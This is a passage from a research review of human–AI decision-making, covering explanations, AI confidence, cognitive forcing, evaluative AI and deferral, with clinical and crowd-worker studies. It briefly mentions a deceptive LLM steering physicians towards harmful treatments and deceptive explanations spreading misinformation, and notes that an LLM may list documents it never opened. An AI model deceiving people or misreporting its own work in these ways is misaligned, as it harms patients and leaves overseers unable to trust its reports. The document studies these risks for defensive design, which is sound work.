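Both parties are perfectly calibrated. If each diagnoses illness whenever its own estimate is above 50%, each makes 50 mistakes, with 30 in the first group and 20 in the third. Averaging the two estimates leads to 60 mistakes, because the average in the first group is 65% and every patient there is healthy. Following the more confident party also leads to 60 mistakes.

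Someone with records of earlier patients would make no mistakes, because they would see that the patient is healthy whenever one estimate is 90% and the other 40%. The rule lacks information about who tends to be right when the two disagree, and neither party's calibration provides it. Peng and colleagues conclude that a pair needs such joint records, or independent errors, to have any guarantee. Without either, one party can still safely override the other when it is certain the other is wrong. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that averaging usually fails.

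A person and an AI that learn from the same evidence are unlikely to make independent judgements. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. If both flags come from the same misleading test result, however, the second adds nothing, and a doctor who treats it as confirmation counts the same evidence twice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives this worry some empirical support. It derives how human and AI errors must be related for a pair to gain from working together, and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on several sets of real forecasting questions. Prompting the models to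 make different errors from people helped only a little.

### Should the person be removed?

If the pair scores below the AI, it may seem obvious that the person should go. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The pair scores lower than the AI alone on this task.
2. The score captures everything that matters about the decisions.
3. The AI would do as well on real cases as it did in the test.
4. No other way of combining the person and the AI would beat the AI alone.

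The experiments in the meta-analysis support the first premise for many tasks, but they do not establish the other three.

Accuracy is rarely the only aim. Suppose the AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, 4 of which are missed cancers and the rest false alarms, while the pair makes 30 mistakes but misses only one cancer. If a missed cancer does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the AI's mistakes do more than three times as much harm as the pair's. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that rare, serious errors can justify keeping a person, even one who lowers average accuracy. But the person must catch those errors, and a hospital can't assume that will happen. In the mammography experiment described earlier, readers caught far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. A law that requires a human decision, or a patient's wish for one, is also a reason to keep a person, whether or not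 that person catches any errors.

The third premise fails if the test differs from the job. An AI that reads scans well may lack information the doctor can get by asking, such as that the patient fell last week. The mix of cases also matters, and it can favour either side. In the hotel experiment, the simulated AI scored 73% because the researchers made a third of the reviews a kind it handled badly. It was right on 95% of the others, so on a website with few reviews of the kind it handled badly, it would do much better alone and the person would have less to add.

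As for the fourth premise, researchers have hardly tested the alternatives. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The newer analysis of generative AI found more synergy where the two divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments may explain this. In *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, one of the team, told MIT Sloan that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson and that organisations should redesign whole processes. That is a good reason to run more experiments, but a weaker reason to keep an arrangement that already does worse than the AI alone, because a better one may not turn up.

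Removing the person may well be right for a task like sorting hotel reviews, where mistakes do little harm and the test can closely resemble the job. For a cancer diagnosis, each of the three disputed premises needs its own evidence.

As AI overtakes people on more tasks, the case for keeping them on grounds of accuracy gets harder to make. Suppose the novice from the earlier example, who is right in 70% of 1,000 cases, works with AIs of different accuracy, whose errors are again unrelated to hers:

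| AI's accuracy | Cases where only the AI is right | Cases where only the person is right | Person's share of disagreements won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 140 | 37% |
| 95% | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 99% | 297 | 7 | 2% |

The third column shows the most that a person could add to the AI's score, which falls from 140 cases to 7. The last column shows how often a person would be right when overruling the AI at random. To beat the AI, the person has to be right in more than 50% of the cases where they overrule it, so they need to get better at telling when it is wrong even as the possible gain shrinks. Errors that the person and the AI share would reduce that gain further.

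Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. If people never learn to use the advice better, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option, however little its information overlaps with theirs. If the overlap is small, the person and AI together first do better than either alone. If the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes people perform worse, so it is best to withhold it until the AI improves. If the overlap is large, people never benefit from the advice, and the best choice goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone.

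In the same model, a person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because anything they knew that the AI did not would still be useful. A person working with a very accurate AI therefore helps mostly by supplying information it lacks, such as what a patient says in the consulting room. An employer who keeps people in the process for accuracy should be able to name that information and show from past decisions that people are right more often than not when they overrule the AI.

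## Explanations and stated confidence

To overrule an AI at the right moments, a person needs some sign of when it is wrong. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would provide one. An explanation can be anything a system shows in support of its advice, such as the words in a hotel review that influenced it, the weights in a formula, or a paragraph of argument from an LLM. The hope rests on three premises:

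1. People can understand the reasons they see.
2. The reasons look different when the advice is wrong.
3. People notice the difference and act on it.

If any of these premises fails, explanations may still make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations also have uses that do not depend on the premises, such as helping engineers find faults in a model or telling rejected loan applicants why they were refused.

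### Two disappointing results

In early experiments, people usually did better with AI advice that came with explanations than they did alone, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone had done better still. In one experiment, people identified fake reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with help from an AI that scored 87% by itself. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, even if it doesn't help them understand anything.

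Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school entrance test. Some worked alone, while the rest saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of these also saw an explanation.

On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, highlighting improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because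 most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

The second premise was unlikely to hold for the law-school questions. The explanations came from an exam-preparation book that explained only the right answers, so a team member wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. The experiment is good evidence that convincing arguments for wrong answers mislead people, but weaker evidence about explanations that might expose an AI's mistakes.

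The team also tried showing the evidence for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, because those who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a more thorough kind of explanation by showing people the whole model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a formula's help. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its output, and the formula used either two features of the apartment or all eight. Every version gave the same price for the same apartment, so only the presentation varied.

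People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula predicted its output best, so the first premise held for them. But they followed its estimates no more closely than other people did, even though the formula was more accurate than they were. The first experiment included two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see its workings corrected these errors less than people who could not.

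The likely reason is that the weights drew attention away from the apartments. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them seeing the weights did essentially no harm. A designer who wants people to catch errors on unusual cases may therefore do better to flag those cases than to display the model's weights.

### When checking is cheap

A person who accepts advice without reading the explanation may be saving effort. An explanation offers little help if reading it takes as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes drew its route.

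When people solved easy mazes with AI advice, they followed wrong advice as often with an explanation as without one. In hard mazes, where checking a route takes much less effort than finding one, explanations reduced this over-reliance, and explanations that were easier to read reduced it more. People also over-relied less when a right answer paid more.

Mazes are a special case, though, because anyone can trace a route and see whether it runs into a wall. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

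Two of their examples show that the same kind of explanation can pass or fail this test. In the first, an AI asked where Albert Einstein was born answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace, so the reader doesn't need to check anything else. In the second, an AI asked whether a film review is positive answers yes and highlights some praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader can only find that out by reading the whole review, which is the original task.

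In the film review example, the AI gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer. An AI can also give bad reasons for a right answer, and a reader who spots the flaw may then reject good advice. The second premise fails in both cases. Researchers have put much effort into making explanations faithful, meaning accurate about how the AI reached its answer. If Fok and Weld are right, this does little to help someone deciding a single case, because an accurate account of how the AI weighed each word does not show whether the review is positive.

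Even a poor AI is useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time, working with a person who is right 80% of the time and can always tell when the AI is right. Together they label 10% of the images correctly plus 80% of the remaining 90%, for a total of 82%.

For evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

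| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Synergy in all 5 |
| No | 24 | No synergy in 21; in the other 3, people achieved it without explanations too |

This perfect match supports the theory less strongly than it appears to, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, the results they reviewed were already published, and only five explanations qualified. The theory also implies that explanations can do little for many important decisions. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so no explanation can allow a user to verify the prediction.

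### What newer experiments add

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles on tasks with a right and a wrong answer. XAI stands for explainable AI.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no aid | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
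| Explained advice against the same kind of advice unexplained | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The larger effect includes the benefit of the advice itself. The smaller one measures only what the explanation adds, which is less than one point if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Haag found that this effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, which was not significant, in those with a low risk. It made no significant difference whether explanations showed which features mattered, what change would reverse the AI's answer, or similar past cases. Few explanations of these kinds let a reader verify an answer, so the analysis hardly tests Fok and Weld's theory.

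Accuracy can also rise slightly without people getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. In the experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* mentioned earlier, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an LLM that was right on 75% of the cars. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Overall accuracy rose from about 62.5% to 65.4%, mainly because people agreed more with an AI that was usually right. They would have scored 75% if they had followed its advice every time.

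Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and on the written specifications alone. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether these two assessments agreed or not. People nevertheless followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree, and did not change their behaviour when they saw them conflict. A display that looks like independent confirmation can therefore persuade people even when it carries no information about whether the advice is right.

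Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in three steps, and could change their answer at each:

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
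| After also seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved accuracy, while the explanation only made people more confident. An experimenter who measured only confidence or satisfaction would have called the explanation a success.

Cohen and colleagues also found the clearest recent counterexample. Eighty other people answered law-school questions with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, and those who also read an LLM's explanation scored 72.5%. The explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 89% of the right answers, against 63% without explanations, and corrected 48% of the wrong ones, against 28%. Explanations written by experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, raised the score only to 55.5%.

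This may be because verbal arguments are easier to check than descriptions of visual patterns: a reader can follow an argument step by step and may find the faulty step. The LLM's arguments for wrong answers may also have contained more visible flaws than arguments a person had polished. But the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it, because each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, at least one of which is probably a misprint.

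A larger experiment found no such benefit. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from an LLM, and three quarters also read an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. None of the three kinds of explanation detectably changed how accurate people's predictions were.

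People followed the AI's predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase was in following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but did not make them follow the AI more than neutral ones did. Predictions in these tasks are hard to verify, because people cannot tell for certain from a table of facts about a student's home and study habits whether the student will pass.

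The explanations in such experiments may contain useful information that people overlook. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments to estimate how much an ideal reader could gain from them. Better use of explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in spotting deceptive texts and 15% in judging the tone of reviews, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction. For these tasks, the third premise may be the weaker one. But the estimates are upper bounds, because they assume a reader who already knows how every cue relates to the truth.

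### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

A system can also tell people how likely its advice is to be right. Two measures describe the quality of this stated confidence. Calibration is how closely it matches accuracy, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

A system's stated confidence can be well calibrated without separating its correct advice from its errors, and the reverse is also possible. If an AI is right in 80% of cases and always reports 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the figure never helps anyone decide which advice to reject. Another AI might report 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. It is very poorly calibrated, but anyone who learns the pattern can catch every error.

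Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information, and 1 means that it separates the two perfectly. In their model, confidence on a suitable scale follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones:

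d = (average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong) ÷ standard deviation

sensitivity = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two averages are one standard deviation apart, sensitivity is 0.76.

An ideal user works out how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and follows it whenever that rate exceeds her own chance of being right. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better adviser. Suppose she is right in 55% of cases, and the AI's errors are unrelated to hers. If the AI is right in 66% of cases but has a sensitivity of 0.5, she can do no better than follow it every time and score 66%. If the AI is right in only 55% of cases but has perfect sensitivity, she can tell from its confidence which answers are right and follow only those. In the other 45 cases out of 100, she uses her own judgement and gets about 25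 right, for a total of about 80%.

Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. After answering, each person saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs and could then revise their own answer.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
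| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, greater sensitivity raised people's final accuracy by 11 points. The AI with 55% accuracy and high sensitivity helped people more than the three 66% AIs with lower sensitivity did. But people made slightly less than full use of the signal. With the most sensitive 66% AI, they scored 78%, while Li and Steyvers' formula gives about 82% for an ideal user with the same unaided accuracy.

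The conditions were favourable because each person made 100 decisions and learned the right answer after every one, so they could work out how far to trust the AI's stated confidence. A doctor who rarely hears how a case turned out cannot do this. Real systems also vary in sensitivity. Across 102 versions of older open LLMs, Li and Steyvers found that more accurate models usually had higher sensitivity, but with clear exceptions. Engineers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the numbers, for instance by showing 90% confidence as 70%, but this does not improve sensitivity because the answers keep the same order when ranked by confidence.

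Showing probabilities does not guarantee better decisions either. In Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment, people who saw the AI's probability for every option scored 47%, about the same as those who saw only its answer. In a puzzle experiment by the same team, people who saw probabilities scored 60.5%, but they did not fully use the information in them. A simple rule that took the AI's answer when its top option was well ahead, and the person's answer otherwise, would have scored 69.5% on the same puzzles.

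### How people read an LLM's certainty

LLMs usually express confidence in words, through phrases such as "probably" and an assured or hesitant tone. Tone helps a reader only if it changes when the answer is likely to be wrong. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, a short change to the prompt turned a neutral explanation into an extremely persuasive one, while the prediction stayed the same in at least 55 of the 58 cases prepared for each task, so a reader would have been wrong to take the persuasive tone as a sign of greater certainty.

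People do seem to read explanations this way. In a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues summarise, people who read an LLM's explanations thought the LLM was more accurate than its own confidence warranted. Li and Steyvers draw the more hopeful lesson from the same study that people get better at identifying which answers are likely to be right when an LLM's wording conveys its confidence well. The follow-up trial described earlier, in which physicians did better with cues about the likely accuracy of the advice, is consistent with this.

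A permanent disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes is a cruder remedy. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which such a disclaimer tended to improve reliance on an LLM, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down. The disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it cannot show which ones are wrong, and any benefit must come from making people more careful in general.

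The wording of an explanation does not protect people from an LLM that someone has set up to mislead them. Marusich and colleagues also cite work by Danry and colleagues, in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The physicians whom a deceptive LLM steered towards harmful treatments had the same problem, because false reasons can be worded as fluently as true ones.

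### An explanation that exposes an error

Consider again the man with a chest infection whose penicillin allergy appears only in an old hospital letter. The LLM has overlooked the letter and recommends amoxicillin. It could support this advice in several ways:

| Text beside the recommendation | What the doctor can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Amoxicillin is a common first choice for this infection." | Nothing; this is true whether or not the man is allergic |
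| "Confidence: 92%." | Guess whether he is one of the other 8%, with no hint of what might be wrong |
| "No known allergies." | Check the claim that matters, but only by reading the whole file |
| "No allergy in the medication list or clinic notes. Three hospital letters not searched," with links to the letters | Open three letters and find the allergy |

Only the text about the unsearched letters gives the doctor a practical way to catch the error. It identifies a fact that would make the advice wrong and shows where the search for that fact stopped, so the doctor can finish the search even on a busy morning. If the LLM had read the letter but misunderstood it, a list of searched documents would not be enough. The doctor would need to see the letter's sentence about penicillin next to the claim that the man has no allergies.

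Finding the allergy rules out amoxicillin, but finding nothing in three letters does not prove the drug safe, because the allergy may never have been recorded in the file. The list of searched documents should come from the software's log of the files the LLM read, because an LLM that writes the list itself may include a letter it never opened.

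## Making people think before they accept advice

A list of unsearched letters protects the patient only if the doctor reads it and opens them. Because people often skip explanations, some designers have tried changing the steps of the decision instead. Cognitive forcing is any interface feature that makes a person think about a case before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" or explicitly rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In decision-support software it usually takes one of three forms:

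- Answer first: the person records a decision before the advice appears, and may then change it.
- Advice on request: the advice stays hidden until the person asks for it.
- Delay: the advice appears after a wait, during which the person may start to form a view.

### Fewer bad suggestions accepted, but no overall gain

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three forms on 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without it, some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and the rest had to answer, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

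| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people without an AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but they also followed good advice less often. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly.

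Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these two differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people tended to handle the AI's errors best when using the systems they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses an interface by user satisfaction may therefore reject the version that best protects users from those errors.

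Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised how often the people who enjoy it chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. For the others, the rise was from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient alone (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence for unequal benefits is fairly weak. The people who enjoy effortful thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice, while the others rated the two about equally.

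A delay gives people time to think but doesn't direct their attention to anything in particular. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared more specific prompts. In the study, 214 people reviewed an LLM's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group identified the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

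People accepted faulty work least often after examining assumptions and most often after the "what if" questions, even though they found the "what if" questions more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that examining assumptions reduces over-reliance. However, none of the prompts did significantly better than no prompt at all, and combining the two did not help. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the choice of prompt matters than that prompting works.

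### Who should go first?

Answering before seeing the AI's advice protects a person's view from its influence, but may also make them reluctant to change their mind. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight gave their own answers before seeing the AI's.

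The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where the correct answer was most certain, they were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw its answers from the start. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%.

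Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer changed only 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. They took no longer to do the task, but were much less likely to say that the AI made them faster. The group was small, but it behaved similarly to the knee radiologists, who also answered first and ignored most of the advice that could have corrected them.

But people do not always hold on to a first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who gave an estimate before seeing the AI's moved about halfway towards it on average, with a weight of advice of 0.51. They did so whether or not the advice would improve their estimate, and relied on it more under time pressure. One possible reason for the difference is that an estimate can shift a little, whereas a radiologist who has marked a finding as absent can only change that answer by reversing it.

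Other studies do not clearly show whether people should answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which answering first slightly improved people's predictions, but the experiment on predicting arrests, described earlier, found no clear difference in accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Handing over a case can differ from joint review in more than order, so this finding does not establish whether the clinician or the AI should go first.

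Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors an LLM's advice before and after they gave their own answers. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 that the team had instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's suggested diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

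| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did significantly better with either arrangement than with ordinary resources. The three-point difference between the two arrangements was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors scored about nine points higher if they saw the AI's opinion first. That difference was significant, though its confidence interval ran from 1 to 16 points.

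Going first may give the AI more influence, which would explain these results because the AI scored well above doctors with ordinary resources. With a weaker AI, the same order could do harm. The trial provides weaker evidence that comparing opinions helped, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. The 75% also comes from the first answers of the doctors who later received a second opinion, so some of their improvement could have come from looking at the case again.

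The doctors also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues checked in 58 cases whether the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. It did in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had gone first. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A doctor may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly copied her diagnosis. Software could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

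### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the source of the problem. Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, offers evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Most decision support resembles Bluster, and Miller wants more like Prudence.

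An evaluative AI system may narrow down the options but does not recommend one. Miller draws on research showing that experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation can make them fixate on one option too early. Evaluative AI is meant to build on intuitive judgement, which cognitive forcing is usually meant to interrupt. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

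A doctor considering amoxicillin for the man with the chest infection would see the reasons for and against it, and could then ask about another drug. If the LLM had found the hospital letter, the reasons against amoxicillin would include his penicillin allergy, which is decisive. If it had missed the letter, amoxicillin would look as good as it would in an ordinary recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the AI was right about half of them. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

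| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with right predictions | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the whole experiment | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. Showing people evidence on every option gave the best score and took no significant extra time. But people still made mistakes when the evidence was misleading. In a follow-up in which people explained their answers, strong evidence for a medium price led them to choose it for a house that had sold for a high one. The AI was also wrong unusually often, so any design that made people agree with it less had an advantage.

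A second test, Kornowicz's (2024) *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, was less encouraging. In it, 375 people estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence for and against had an average Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.20 for people without an AI and 0.17 for those who saw only an AI's recommendation. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The differences were not significant, and four estimates per person is a noisy measure, but there was no sign that evaluative AI helped. People using it also took longer, at 52 seconds per estimate compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation, and only 63% of them opened the evidence every time.

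Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy might not reveal. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They then separated people's ability to tell the two kinds of set apart from the amount of evidence they required before saying yes:

discrimination, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

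threshold, c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of genuine themes a person reports, F is the share of false themes they report, and Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone with an H of 69% and an F of 31% has a d′ of 1 and a threshold of 0. Someone with an H of 50% and an F of 16% discriminates equally well but has a threshold of 0.5, because they need more evidence before reporting a theme.

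Neither accuracy nor discrimination differed significantly between the designs. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34, while evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly. People given only the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". It would be serious for a forensic analyst identifying suspects, because it means more false accusations. But the baseline threshold in their analysis was a very cautious 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards a more balanced standard.

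Withholding a recommendation may have benefits besides accuracy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, potential patients trusted a doctor's decision less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had supplied only analyses or images. These were reactions to written scenarios, though, and do not show that doctors would make better decisions without a suggested diagnosis.

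### When friction pays

Whether an extra step improves accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is right. The table applies the success rates from the meal experiment to AIs of different accuracy, assuming that people would treat right and wrong advice just as they did there:

| AI's accuracy | People right with immediate advice | People right with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 47% |
| 75% | 56% | 57% |
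| 95% | 69% | 65% |

With the 95%-accurate AI, forcing people to think first would prevent about 10 errors per 1,000 meals but cause about 48 by making people reject good advice. It would be worthwhile only if accepting bad advice did at least about five times as much harm as rejecting good advice. These figures are only a rough guide, because people may well trust a more accurate AI more, but they show why a design that helps people use a mediocre AI can do harm when the AI is good.

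The extra thinking also has to be worth the time. Benk and Miller found a difference of roughly 20 seconds per decision, which adds more than half an hour to a day of 100 cases. That is hard to justify for routine decisions with small consequences, or for a novice who cannot recognise the AI's errors however long she looks. It is much easier to justify for a rare, serious decision by someone who knows enough to check the advice and has information the AI lacks.

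Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. One way would be to require the user to answer first when the AI's confidence is low, provided that low confidence does predict errors. Another is to add a step when there is a known danger. Before showing a recommendation for penicillin, the clinic's software could ask the doctor to check with the patient about allergies. This would take a few seconds in a small share of consultations, and the patient's answer could reveal an allergy that the LLM had missed.

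## Dividing cases between people and machines

Cognitive forcing and evaluative AI change how a person meets the AI's output, but the person still has to decide every case and judge what the AI offers. Researchers have seldom tried anything else: only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. There are at least three other ways to divide the work. In breast screening they would look like this:

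| Arrangement | Who judges a scan |
|---|---|
| Advice on every case | A radiologist reads every scan with the AI's opinion on screen |
| Deferral | The AI decides the scans it handles well and leaves the rest to a radiologist |
| Triage | The AI's score determines whether one radiologist or two read the scan |
| Independent judgement | A radiologist and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines the two |

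### How deferral works

Deferral needs two pieces of software, a classifier that answers cases and a rejector that determines whether to use the classifier's answer or pass the case to a person. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), online platforms use a simple form of deferral when a filter catches plainly unacceptable posts and human moderators screen the rest.

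Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a rejector for photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, about seven in ten of which contain no animal. It works in four steps:

1. The classifier gives each photograph a score from 0 (certainly empty) to 1 (certainly an animal).
2. The designers collect past photographs for which they know the score, a volunteer's answer and the truth.
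3. They try many pairs of cut-offs. For each pair, they count the right answers if volunteers decide the photographs that score between the cut-offs and the classifier decides the others. They keep the best pair that does not send volunteers too many photographs.
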